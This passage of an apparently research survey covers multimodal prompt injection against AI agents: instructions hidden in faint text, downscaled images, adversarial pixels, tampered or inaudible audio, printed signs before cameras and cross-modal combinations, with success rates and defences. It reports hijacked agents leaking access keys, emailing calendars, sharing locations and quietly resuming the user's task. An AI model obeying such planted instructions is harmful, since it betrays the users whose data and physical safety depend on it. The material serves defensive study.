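A short safety instruction had a much greater effect. It told agents to refuse malicious or illegal activity and to put this rule above all others, and it cut the mean to 19.54%. By contrast, the warning that Cao and colleagues added to system prompts in VPI-Bench reduced attacks for some combinations of model and platform and increased them for others. The nature of the attacks may explain part of the difference. Many of the forged alerts in MMA-SafetyBench requested something drastic, such as resetting a device or sending financial details to a stranger, and a model told to refuse malicious requests can recognise those. The attacks were also fixed in advance, not adjusted to get past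 the new instruction. Even with the instruction, GLM-4.6V had an attack success rate of 46.89% on desktops.

### Text too faint or small to notice

People skip the fine print on a web page, but an agent may process all of it. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) hid harmful commands in such text. The study tested six agents on 234 web pages and gave the same pages to 39 people for comparison. Agents built on more advanced models, such as GPT-4o, were more capable but also easier to manipulate. OpenAI's Operator resisted more attacks but often failed to finish the task. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that an agent is too cautious to be helpful, which is a reason to report task completion as well.

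Other attacks hide instructions in a large image so that they become visible only when the harness shrinks it. Trail of Bits, a security firm, presents this method in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). The firm used it to extract user data through Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, and describes attacks on other products, including Google Assistant and Vertex AI Studio. These were demonstrations on working products, without success rates comparable to those of the benchmarks.

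Both methods get past the maintainer's check of the screenshot. Enlarging the file wouldn't reveal an instruction that exists only in the shrunken copy, so the maintainer would have to see the image exactly as the model received it.

### Optimised pixel changes

The most technical attacks alter an image's pixels and need no readable words. An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how small changes to the pixels will affect the output, and adjust the image until the model produces a chosen response. The altered image still looks like a normal photograph to a person.

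In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) applied the method to agents that operate a Windows computer. They altered part of a desktop wallpaper, or an image in a social media post, so that an agent would produce a harmful command when it took a screenshot. The altered area covered about a seventh of the screen. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 Vision models from 2024.

An image prepared for a single screen failed completely on any other. Images prepared on a range of tasks and screens also worked on tasks and screens not used in preparing them. There, they succeeded every time when the model always chose its most likely next token, and in 75–90% of attempts when its sampling was more random. They also worked, less reliably, when the agent reached the social media post only after several steps of another task. But an image prepared for three Llama models failed on a fourth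 from the same family.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that the threat is serious anyway. If agents become as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. This argument is somewhat convincing for widely used open models, but less so for an agent whose model the attacker cannot inspect, because the success rate may then be zero.

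An attacker can also use pixel changes to influence an agent's choice. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) altered product pictures and profile photographs so that shopping and booking agents would select the attacker's listing. This is a borderline case of prompt injection because the picture contains nothing a person would call an instruction, but the agent still departs from what its user wanted. In 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop, the attack succeeded 91.9% of the time on average, counting only clicks that the browser carried out. The best earlier method succeeded 17.4% of the time by the same measure.

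Agents that selected the wrong listing usually completed the task with it. In the tests that followed one type of agent to the end of the task, the attack succeeded at the selection step in 90.0% of cases, and the agent completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. Most of the remaining failures came from page errors, pop-ups and login requirements. These rates are high for an attack that changes only one small picture, but the models were old and mostly small, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. The 91.9% rate was also measured on page layouts that the researchers had used to prepare the images.

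An attacker on a real site can rarely alter more than one such picture. *MIRAGE* (2026), like the work of Han and colleagues, limits the attacker to a bounded part of an otherwise trusted page.

The main obstacle to attacks that use invisible noise is access to the model. *Repeat-After-Me* tested three methods that prepare images on open models, trying the images on six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the methods never succeeded. The third reached a 10% success rate for tool calls on Gemini 3.1 Pro and no more than 1% anywhere else. For users of closed commercial agents, a visible line of text was probably a greater threat than invisible noise. That could change if someone finds a method that transfers better.

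### From text to action to damage

For an attack to affect the computer, it must change the model's output, the harness must recognise that output as a valid action, and the action must work. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) measured these three stages separately.

The researchers put optimised image patches on web pages, preparing each patch with full access to the model it would attack. Each patch was meant to make the agent open a terminal and run a command, for example to copy a private key, alter a settings file or stop a service. The researchers combined 15 such goals with two websites and four harmless user tasks, then ran every combination on five small open models, for 600 cases in all.

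| Stage | What counted as success | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The model produced the attacker's target text | 507 | 84.5% |
| Action | The harness recognised the output as the target action | 282 | 47.0% |
| Environment | A check of the computer confirmed the intended change | 122 | 20.3% |

Measuring only whether the models produced the target text would have given a rate four times as high as the rate of actual harm. Some attempts produced the text but failed because of malformed commands, and others because of clicks in the wrong place or steps in the wrong order. The gap varied greatly between models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained to operate screens, produced the target text in every case but never caused the intended change. Qwen3.5-4B produced the text in 89.2% of cases and caused the change in 55.8%.

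Cao and colleagues saw a similar result with a UI-TARS agent, which was deceived by their attacks but protected mainly by its inability to carry them out. This protection is likely to disappear as agents improve, so the ratio between the stages should not be applied to stronger models. The rates in MMA-SafetyBench can't be scaled down by the same factor either, because its attacks and models were different.

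Some conditions also favoured the attacker. Each patch was made for the model it attacked, and all four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal. In a separate check, a patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at the spot it was made for, but in none of 96 trials when the researchers moved it elsewhere on the page. A change of page layout might therefore have been enough to defeat it.

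In some of the successful attacks, the agent ran the attacker's command and then went back to the user's task. One agent copied a file into the attacker's folder, then continued installing the program its user had requested.

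## Instructions hidden in sound

An agent receives an image because someone uploaded it or opened a web page, but a microphone picks up everything within range. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main reason to study voice agents separately. If the maintainer of the calendar app is in a shared office when dictating the request to fix the date bug, the agent may also receive a colleague's phone call, the radio, and anything a stranger chooses to play, all in the same stream as the request. A sound is also over in seconds, while a forged alert stays on the screen for a while, and someone who is talking at the time may not notice the sound.

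GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, listens continuously. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, the company's earlier voice models waited for silence before they answered, so a short pause or background noise could make them interrupt. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers tried "audio-specific perturbations", but gives no success rate for injected speech. The voice model cannot run code and has few tools of its own, but it delegates harder work to other models, so a stranger's request might still reach a model that can do more with it.

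Voice agents can mistake other voices for the caller's even when nobody is attacking them. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line with 14 voice systems, including GPT-Live 1, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice. The agents completed 38.7% of calls with no background sound and 41.4% with street noise, but only 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. In the logs, agents answered the broadcast as if the caller had spoken. Two of the systems ran without noise reduction, which probably made the results worse. The callers, also AI models, could hear the agent but not see what it did. Of the 2,072 calls they considered successful, 54.2% had failed.

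An attacker can tamper with a recording that the user later gives to the agent, or play a sound while the user is talking to it. Tampering gives the attacker precise control of the sound, but the successful methods require detailed knowledge of the model. A sound played in the room can work without that knowledge, but it has to work despite distance, echo and the user's own voice.

Both problems are older than language-model agents. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) described noises that voice assistants recognised as commands but people did not. The University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA) later publicised an attack called NUIT, in which a video playing on one device carries commands to a nearby voice assistant.

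### Tampered recordings

Chen and colleagues tested tampered recordings in April 2026 with a method they call AudioHijack. Their attacker has white-box access to the model and can alter the audio file, but cannot see or change what the user types or says. The stranger in the bug report is in a similar position, but would also need to know which model the maintainer uses and have the weights of that model or a closely related one.

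AudioHijack alters a recording so that the model's reply contains text the attacker has chosen. If the text is a false statement, the user takes it for the answer. If it is a request to use a tool, the harness may carry it out. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues also planted instructions in the model's reply, but people could easily hear the changes to the sound. AudioHijack makes its changes resemble the natural echo of a room.

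Chen and colleagues altered recordings to try to cause six kinds of misbehaviour in 13 open audio-language models, most of which had at least 7 billion parameters. The six were claiming to be unable to hear the audio, refusing ordinary requests, stating falsehoods, passing on phishing links, adopting a different persona, and misusing tools. The researchers tested each recording with 100 user instructions that they had not used to prepare it. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%.

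Only three of the models (Ultravox-v5, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini) could use tools. The recordings made them run web searches, download a file, and email the user's calendar entries to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini completed the calendar attack in only 59% of trials because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

SpeechGPT, from 2023, was much harder to hijack than the other models. Attacks on it had success rates of 15–42% across the five kinds of misbehaviour that don't involve tools. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its codebook, which represents all sound with 1,000 entries. The other two models that rely on a codebook alone have more than 16,300, so a small change in the sound can more easily alter the model's input. A coarse codebook therefore offers some protection, but it probably also loses detail in the user's speech.

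#### Commercial agents

For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues then selected 50 recordings that had worked on open models and sent them to three commercial agents. Tool misuse succeeded in 58% of trials on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal-instruct, 65% on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini-latest and 41% on its larger Voxtral-Small-latest. Phishing links transferred less well, succeeding in only 14% of trials on Voxtral-Small-latest. Recordings that had not already worked on open models would presumably do worse. The researchers reported the weaknesses to Microsoft and Mistral.

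All three agents are closely related to models whose weights anyone can download. Futurism's *The Quiet Place* gives this as the reason an attack that needs a model's full weights still affected commercial products. It also quotes the lead author, Meng Chen, as saying that preparing a signal takes about half an hour and that an attacker can then reuse it whatever the user says. The study has no results for agents such as GPT-Live, which have no closely related open-weight model, and Chen and colleagues say their recordings transfer poorly between model families.

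#### Whether anyone would notice

The title of CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* is slightly misleading, because people can hear an AudioHijack recording, though they may not notice that it has been altered. Whether they would notice is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues assessed the alteration with software measures of sound quality rather than with listeners. They also compared each altered recording with a copy of the original to which they had added echo, so the scores do not show whether a person would find the echo odd. The echo probably wouldn't attract much attention in a screen recording made at home.

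The attack succeeded less often in longer recordings. With 15 seconds of audio altered, it worked 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%. These figures are for one small model, Gemma-3n, and for the simple aim of making it claim that it could not hear.

#### Defences against tampering

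A warning in the prompt, with examples of injected instructions, reduced the attack success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its own reply caught 28% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 4%. This self-check caught blatant misbehaviour more often than false claims that the audio was empty, which look like ordinary technical faults.

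The best detector measured how much attention the model gave to the recording compared with the user's instruction. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. It caught only 69% when the attacker adapted to evade it, and adapting lowered the attacker's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector requires access to the model's internal activity, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

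### Sound that overlaps the user's voice

Liu and colleagues studied the other route in July 2026 with the AudioAgentSecurity benchmark. Their attacker is near the user, has only black-box access, and plays an instruction while the user is speaking. The 11 models they tested included GPT-4o Audio, four Gemini models and three from the Qwen family. Each model received audio in which a malicious request overlapped a harmless one, and could use simulated tools for tasks such as banking, home security and software development. In one case, the user asked the agent to build a software project, and the injected speech made it export the project's access keys.

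The benchmark has ten attack methods in three classes. Inaudible attacks use sound that microphones pick up but people can't hear. Low-intelligibility attacks sound like noise or distorted speech. Semantic-confusion attacks use clearly audible speech that the user is unlikely to understand because it is very fast, in a dialect or in a foreign language.

The average attack success rate across all models and methods was 49.37%, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, at 69.10%. These averages probably understate the risk from an attacker who can choose a method. Two of the ten methods succeeded less than 8% of the time on average, while the most effective one succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

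The attacks also disrupted the users' own tasks, cutting the share of harmless requests that the models completed from 76% to 25%. One method hijacked the agent in only 6% of trials, but the agent still completed just 23% of the users' requests, so much of the damage must have come from the interference itself rather than the hijacking. A user would often notice that something had gone wrong, though the access keys might already have been stolen. This differs from the visual attacks where the agent ran the attacker's command and then finished its job.

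These rates come from simulated tools, and Liu and colleagues warn that a real product might not carry out the same actions. A bank's app, for example, might ask for a fingerprint. Another language model, Qwen-Max, helped judge whether each agent had followed the attacker, which adds some uncertainty. The researchers mixed the sounds in software for the main test, so they needed separate experiments to test sounds played in a room.

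### Capability and susceptibility

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least affected model but also the worst at following its user's instructions. The table compares it with Gemini 3 Pro and two other models.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.00% | 26.95% | 10.10% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 83.00% | 49.60% | 29.30% |
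| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.00% | 69.10% | 41.00% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.50% | 45.10% | 34.60% |

A model that fails at 58% of ordinary spoken requests in good conditions will fail at many of the attacker's requests too. Dividing each model's attack success rate by the share of harmless tasks it completed without an attack roughly corrects for this. The result is 0.64 for Flash-Lite and 0.74 for Gemini 3 Pro, so most of the apparent difference in security disappears. Liu and colleagues call this pattern a capability paradox, and suggest that better hearing makes a model more sensitive to hidden instructions.

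Attacks tended to succeed more often on models that completed more harmless tasks. The correlation across the 11 models is about 0.79, or 0.63 without Flash-Lite. Qwen3-Omni-Flash is the clearest exception. It performed as well as Gemini 3 Pro without an attack, but its attack success rate was 24 points lower, and the same division gives 0.48. A model can therefore understand audio well without following every spoken instruction, although the study doesn't explain what made this model different.

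### What people nearby noticed

To find out whether users would notice the attacks, Liu and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers from their own laboratory, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 40 with normal hearing. The volunteers asked a Doubao AI Smartphone to check the weather and plan a route while nearby equipment played the hidden instructions. Neither the volunteers nor the people running the trials knew when an attack would come or what form it would take. Each volunteer did ten trials for each class of attack, giving 600 judgments in all.

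The volunteers rarely noticed the inaudible attacks, about 60% of which made the phone carry out the attacker's instruction. They often noticed the low-intelligibility attacks, which can produce sudden, odd noises, though the noises might blend into the background on a busy street. With the semantic-confusion attacks, people tended to hear a voice without understanding the instruction. This is a problem for any defence that relies on the user's suspicion, because overhearing foreign speech in a café gives people no reason to check their phones.

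In a separate demonstration on the same phone, an injected command made the assistant share the user's live location with the attacker by text message. This shows that such an attack can work from beginning to end on a commercial product, but not how often it would succeed. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams.

The study was small, and the volunteers knew they were in an experiment, which probably made them more alert than usual. Older people, who tend to hear high-pitched sounds less well, might notice even less.

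In tests at close range, the average success rate fell from 69% when the attacker's speaker faced the device to 28% when the speaker was at a right angle to it. Attacks generally became less effective with distance, especially inaudible ones, but foreign-language speech still worked in 10 of 12 cases at two to five metres.

### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues also built a defence, Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), which checks the sound before the agent acts on it. Suppose the maintainer is dictating a request while someone else plays a hidden instruction:

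1. CADV separates the sound into the main voice, which should be the maintainer's, and whatever is left. If the remainder is too quiet to matter, the request goes through.
2. It compares the voices on the two tracks. The maintainer doesn't need to register a voice beforehand, because CADV checks only whether both tracks seem to come from the same speaker. It adjusts this test for loudness, since faint voices are harder to identify.
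3. It transcribes the second track and checks whether the words could be a command. CADV blocks the input only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and passes this last check.

The table gives the average attack success rate for each class, calculated from the results for the individual methods.

| Class of attack | Without CADV | With CADV | Reduction in percentage points |
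|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible | 76% | 18% | 58 |
| Low-intelligibility | 34% | 7% | 27 |
| Semantic-confusion | 57% | 23% | 34 |

In tests on Qwen3-Omni-Flash, Liu and colleagues found that CADV did better than two defences that only added warnings to the prompt. Such warnings take effect only after the model has received the mixed sound. Even with CADV in place, some attacks succeeded more often than the average for their class. The best-known inaudible attack still worked 34% of the time, and foreign-language speech worked 29% of the time.

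The false alarm rate depended on how many people were talking. Liu and colleagues mixed 200 harmless requests with recordings from each of six real places. CADV blocked none of the requests in a station, 0.5% on a street, 1% on a bus and 1.5% in a park. It blocked 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room, where several people were talking at once. The third step is partly responsible, because it screens out laughter, filler words and very short remarks but does not check whether a sentence is malicious. A colleague saying "send me the slides after lunch" would probably pass as a possible command. Attacks in meeting rooms are presumably rare, so nearly all blocks there would be mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm the request instead of blocking it, but accept that this would be a nuisance.

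CADV depends on the attacker sounding different from the user. It can fail if the attacker plays back the user's own voice or uses a good clone of it, and Liu and colleagues left tests of both to future work. It also doesn't suit the stranger's bug report, where the narrator isn't supposed to be the maintainer. An AudioHijack recording may contain only one speaker, in which case there would be no second voice to compare.

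An attacker who can tamper with the speech recogniser doesn't need to add any sound. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a recogniser with a backdoor that adds a bank-transfer instruction to the transcript when a particular person speaks. In a sandbox, an otherwise normal agent received the transcript as its user's message and made the transfer. This differs from the usual kind of prompt injection because the attacker has to alter a model first. Comparing voices would not reveal the attack, since the real user is the only person speaking, but anyone who read the transcript would find a sentence the user never said.

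## Video, cameras and physical surroundings

The maintainer can check the stranger's screenshot in a few seconds, but checking the screen recording means watching all of it. Agents with cameras are even harder to supervise, because a robot or a pair of smart glasses captures whatever is in front of it and nobody checks the images before the agent responds.

### Frames, transcripts and captions

Some systems give the model text made from the video, in addition to sampled frames and sometimes the soundtrack. *SAVE* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about videos, added automatic speech transcripts to the end of the prompts of the systems it compared. In its version of one system, VideoTree, a model also wrote a one-sentence caption for each selected frame.

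An instruction could therefore enter through a frame, a line of transcript or a caption. A viewer might miss a remark mumbled under the narration, but if the speech recogniser picks it up, it will appear in the transcript like any other speech. Subtitles supplied by a stranger can differ completely from the audio, and a viewer who has them switched off won't see them. A captioning model might also copy words from the screen into its description, so that the next model receives them as text, to which models tend to give more weight than to words in an image. The captioning prompt in *SAVE* requested only visible actions and objects relevant to the question, which may filter out some planted instructions.

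There seem to be no published success rates for injection through captions or transcripts, so the risk is inferred from how the systems work. Researchers have studied injection through video frames more. In *ARGUS* (2025), Lu, Zeng and colleagues turned planted instructions into three-second clips of text and spliced them into the beginning, middle or end of videos. They tested these on Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model from 2024. *Erase the Injected Region* uses a similar clip and assumes that the user will still think the file is normal. That seems unlikely for white text on a black screen, unless the recording is so long that nobody watches all of it.

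Frame sampling gives some accidental protection against short clips. If a system takes 64 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute recording, a three-second clip has roughly a one-in-three chance of being sampled. The video results of Cui and colleagues do not account for this, because the model was certain to receive their forged alert.

Studies of video jailbreaks can't supply this missing evidence. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (2026), for example, uses generated clips to convey a harmful request from the user, so it doesn't test whether a model would obey a harmless-looking instruction in a stranger's recording.

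### Order and timing

People can discount a message that flashes between two unrelated shots because they notice that it doesn't belong. A model can do the same only if it tracks what came before and after the message, and the leading models of 2025 were bad at this.

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, made spatial changes to some videos, such as inserting an object or shifting the colours, and temporal changes to others, by shuffling frames, mixing scenes or cutting out several seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 91.3% of the spatial changes but only 30.6% of the temporal ones. The figures were 78.8% and 9.3% for GPT-5-nano, and 68.4% and 3.1% for Qwen3-VL-235B. People identified 93% of the spatial changes and 97% of the temporal ones. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, larger models were much better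 at spotting spatial changes but no better at spotting temporal ones.

In another test, the researchers covered most of each frame, so that a viewer had to combine several frames to see the whole scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about timing fell from 74% to 8%, although it received 24 frames per second. People still answered nearly all the questions they had got right before. When the researchers arranged the same covered frames in a grid in a single picture, every model recovered most of its lost accuracy. The models could evidently use the fragments but had trouble combining them across time. In one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision encoder passed no attention between one small group of frames and the next.

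This probably makes a passing overlay hard to discount. The language model can read the words from a single frame, but it has to compare frames to tell that they appeared only briefly. Sethuraman and colleagues planted no instructions, however, so their study doesn't measure how often an attacker could exploit the weakness. An alert that covers one corner of a normal frame might also count as a spatial change, which the best models detected well. But those models had been asked to look for anomalies, and an agent trying to fix a date bug has not.

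Models also deferred to false statements about what a video showed, which the researchers attributed to a user claiming to be a video expert. Of the 11 models in this test, only Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more than half of the false statements, at 78.9%. A model has some reason to trust its user, so the result may not apply to statements from third parties. If it does, a false line in a transcript could outweigh what the frames show.

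### Printed signs in front of a camera

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured whether printed instructions could redirect agents that see through cameras:

- Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs to mislead drones and vehicles that ran on GPT-4o or InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model.
- Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested signs in two simulators and on a ground vehicle with a camera.
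- Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, placed notes on a table where a robot arm would sort fruit and vegetables.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, photographed printed instructions through Meta smart glasses.

| Study | System | Kind of trial | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | Drone choosing a roof to land on | Simulated images | GPT-4o 71.4%, InternVL2.5 52.2% |
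| Burbano and colleagues | Drone looking for a police car | Simulated images | GPT-4o 91.0%, InternVL2.5 66.5% |
| Burbano and colleagues | Driving agent | Real road photographs, signs added digitally | GPT-4o 81.9%, InternVL2.5 51.3% |
| Burbano and colleagues | Small robot car | Physical signs | GPT-4o 87.8–92.5%, InternVL2.5 42.1–54.3% |
| Ling and colleagues | Agents in a city and indoors | Simulated | 16–98% across ten models |
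| Ling and colleagues | Ground vehicle | Physical signs | 80–98% across six models |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Planner for a robot arm | Photographs of physical notes, no arm movement | GPT-4o 27.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4%, Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Smart glasses | Photographs of physical signs | 0–100%, depending on model and task |

The first three rows are for images that Burbano and colleagues did not use to design the signs. The rates for InternVL2.5 include many ordinary mistakes. As a driving agent, it chose the attacker's preferred action 33.1% of the time when the picture contained no sign, compared with 2.1% for GPT-4o.

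*Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (UC Santa Cruz, 2026) describes a robot car driving in the corridors of a university building. A second car blocked its path, so the right command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the wrong command in 4.3% of cases without a misleading sign, 87.8% with a sign on the blocking car, and 92.5% with a sign beside the path. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe. The researchers calculated these rates from the model's commands in response to photographs, not by counting collisions. They also ran complete drone landings in a simulator, where the drone chose a dangerous roof over a safe one in 92% of runs with a sign and in none without.

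Samarakoon and colleagues found much lower success rates, partly because they averaged over 20 fixed notes, some of which never worked, whereas the other two robot studies first searched for effective wording. Notes that looked like ordinary labels had no effect on any model. Notes that claimed official authority succeeded in 57–80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the operator worded the task, but in no more than 13.3% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A more detailed command from the operator didn't necessarily protect the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was most vulnerable, at 41.2%, when the operator spelled out the full sorting rule.

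Li and colleagues took more than 200 photographs and gave them to 12 models rather than testing the glasses' own assistant. One task imitated a visually impaired person near some stairs asking whether the way ahead was safe. The attack succeeded every time on Qwen3-VL-235B, 61.5% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and never on Gemini 3 Flash. However, signs made Gemini 3 Flash give wrong directions to an exit in 53.8% of cases. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 60% for real-world settings, which conflicts with the 100% in its detailed results. Most of the rates are multiples of about 3.8%, which suggests only about 26 trials for each model and task. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight.

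This is thin evidence about robots in use in December 2026. All four studies used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, as do most of the models that Ling and colleagues tested. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists other attacks that researchers have tested only in simulation, including a prompt injection attack on navigation agents. Some of the attacks it lists as tested on real robots are jailbreaks or interference with sensors, which are different problems.

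### What the attacker has to do

A malicious instruction on a printed sign can reach only the agents that pass it, while one on a web page can reach agents anywhere that load the page. Someone also has to put the sign in place, and the camera has to be able to read it.

In the ground vehicle tests, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five metres, where the range across all six models was 5–36%. When the camera viewed the sign from 60 degrees to one side, the rate was only 3–31%, although Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to viewing angle. Darkness mattered less, with success rates of 55–97% at night. In Li and colleagues' tests with the glasses, the rate on Qwen3-VL-235B also fell with distance, from 66.7% at one metre to 28.6% at two and a half metres, while dim light and a 45-degree angle each reduced it by less than ten percentage points.

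Attackers also have less time on roads. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers four metres in about 0.3 seconds, so a sign that works only within that distance might appear in very few frames, or none. A slow indoor robot keeps the sign in view for longer, and the text grows larger in the camera image as the robot approaches. An attacker could use a bigger sign on a road, but people would be more likely to notice and remove it.

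Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the model in advance and knows its system prompt, while Ling and colleagues assume one who can't query the system and knows little more than its public name. This makes the high success rates in Ling's study more worrying, at least for models of that generation. Neither attacker has to break into a computer. The evidence can also disappear quickly, as with a sound played in a room, because an attacker who uses a screen can clear it afterwards.

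These attacks take extra effort, but the main reason to take them seriously is the harm they could cause. A collision can't be undone the way a fraudulent purchase sometimes can, and a moving vehicle may leave no time for a person to confirm an action. None of the four studies measured harm to people. Ling and colleagues note that vision-language models are currently too slow for many safety-critical driving decisions, so vehicles mostly use them in supporting roles. Smart glasses may be the more immediate concern, because a blind person could act straight away on a wrong answer about the stairs.

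### Signs that the agent should follow

An agent that ignored every sign would be dangerous too. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that the same instruction to turn could direct a vehicle around a roadblock, apply only to a car park, or lead it off a cliff. The agent can't tell these cases apart from the wording, so it has to judge the instruction against its surroundings and task. The calendar agent faces a similar problem with the narrator's commands, but it can start from the rule that a stranger's recording has no authority. A robot can't apply that rule to road signs, because strangers put up nearly all of them.

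Chang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both helpful and misleading text in household scenes and image-editing tasks. The models read the text well but often made little use of it when planning. Those with better spatial perception tended to follow misleading text more readily than helpful warnings. The researchers counted an injection as successful if the agent's plan moved closer to the planted goal than to the user's, a looser standard than completing a harmful action.

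The simplest defence is to cover all the text in an image before the model receives it. When Samarakoon and colleagues did this, none of the attacks worked in 5,400 trials. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene was less reliable, reducing the attack success rate from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Neither defence made the robot worse at sorting fruit, which requires no reading, but both could interfere with tasks that do, such as fetching medicine by its label.

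Li and colleagues tried a compromise in which a second language model scores each piece of text and the system blurs only the suspicious ones. In the stairs test, this cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-235B from 100% to 15.3%. They had not adapted the signs to get past the filter, and they warn that the filter may sometimes remove useful information.

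## Attacks that combine several kinds of input

Covering the text in a picture stops an instruction that sits entirely in the picture. The stranger in the calendar app example supplies a written report, a screenshot and a narrated recording, and could make them work together. Researchers use the term "cross-modal" for three different situations:

- An instruction in one modality takes effect in another. Words in the screenshot lead the agent to change the app's code.
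- Two modalities carry the same message and reinforce each other. The written report and the screenshot both tell the agent to skip a test.
- Parts that look harmless alone acquire their meaning together. The text asks the agent to attach the circled file to its public reply, and in the screenshot the circle is around the file that holds the project's access keys.

### From one modality into another

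Most of the image and sound attacks on agents fit the first description. The altered patches in AgentHijack, for example, were part of a web page and resulted in terminal commands.

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes CrossMPI, an attack that alters only the picture but changes how the model interprets the user's typed text as well. This is possible because the model processes the picture and the text in one sequence. The method works on a model's internal activity, so the attacker needs access to some model's weights. If such an attack worked on the maintainer's agent, checking that the typed request had arrived unaltered would not detect it.

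### Signals that reinforce each other

CrossInject, an attack published in 2025, coordinates an altered image with planted text. Its developers tested it on two agents they had built: RecipeMaster, which writes recipes from photographs of ingredients, and PoetryGenius, which writes verse about landscapes. Both ran on open models from 2024, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. The attacker planted an instruction in a local document or web page, telling the agent to do an unrelated job such as editing a text or judging whether a sentence was positive. Because these jobs are harmless, safety training was unlikely to make the models refuse.

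The attacker had black-box access and knew what each agent was for, but not its system prompt. But CrossInject also altered the text command that reached the agent, which someone filing a bug report can't usually do.

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of at least 30.1% over earlier methods. In the detailed results, this figure is in percentage points and is roughly an average, not a minimum. Across the 16 combinations of agent, model, job and hiding place, CrossInject succeeded 61.7% of the time, about 30 points above the average for the two text-only methods in the comparison. Its average lead over the better of those two in each combination was 19 points, and its smallest was 2.6 points (8.3% against 5.7%). An earlier image-only method never succeeded.

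The researchers then removed one component at a time, using the sentence-judging job and local documents. The table gives averages calculated from the individual results for the four pairings of agent and model.

| Contents of the attack | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Planted instruction only | 49% |
| Planted instruction and altered command | 72% |
| Planted instruction and altered image | 71% |
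| All three | 90% |

Removing the altered image lowered the attacker's score by 18 points on average and 28 at most, while removing the altered command lowered it by 19 on average and 47 at most. The paper's text gives the second average as 24.8, which doesn't match its detailed results. Replacing the altered image with random noise worked no better for the attacker than leaving the original image unchanged.

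The image and the text each added about 22 points alone, and together they added 41. Their effects roughly add up, and these figures show no sign that the two amplify each other.

The researchers also tried the attack on a small robot car that ran Qwen2-VL and was supposed to turn aside at a stop sign. The car drove straight on in 4 of 10 runs with the text alone and in 9 of 10 with the full attack. They gave the car the malicious instruction as its user's command, so this test is closer to a jailbreak than to prompt injection.

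An agent may be more likely to follow an instruction simply because it appears twice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *MobileInject*, using phone agents, which receive a screenshot and a text description of the elements on the screen. A message from a stranger appears in both. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, the attack succeeded in 68.8% of cases when the instruction appeared once in the text description, 72.9% when it appeared twice there, and 27.8% when it appeared twice in the image. When it appeared once in each, the attack succeeded in 85.4% of cases, so repetition doesn't explain the whole effect.

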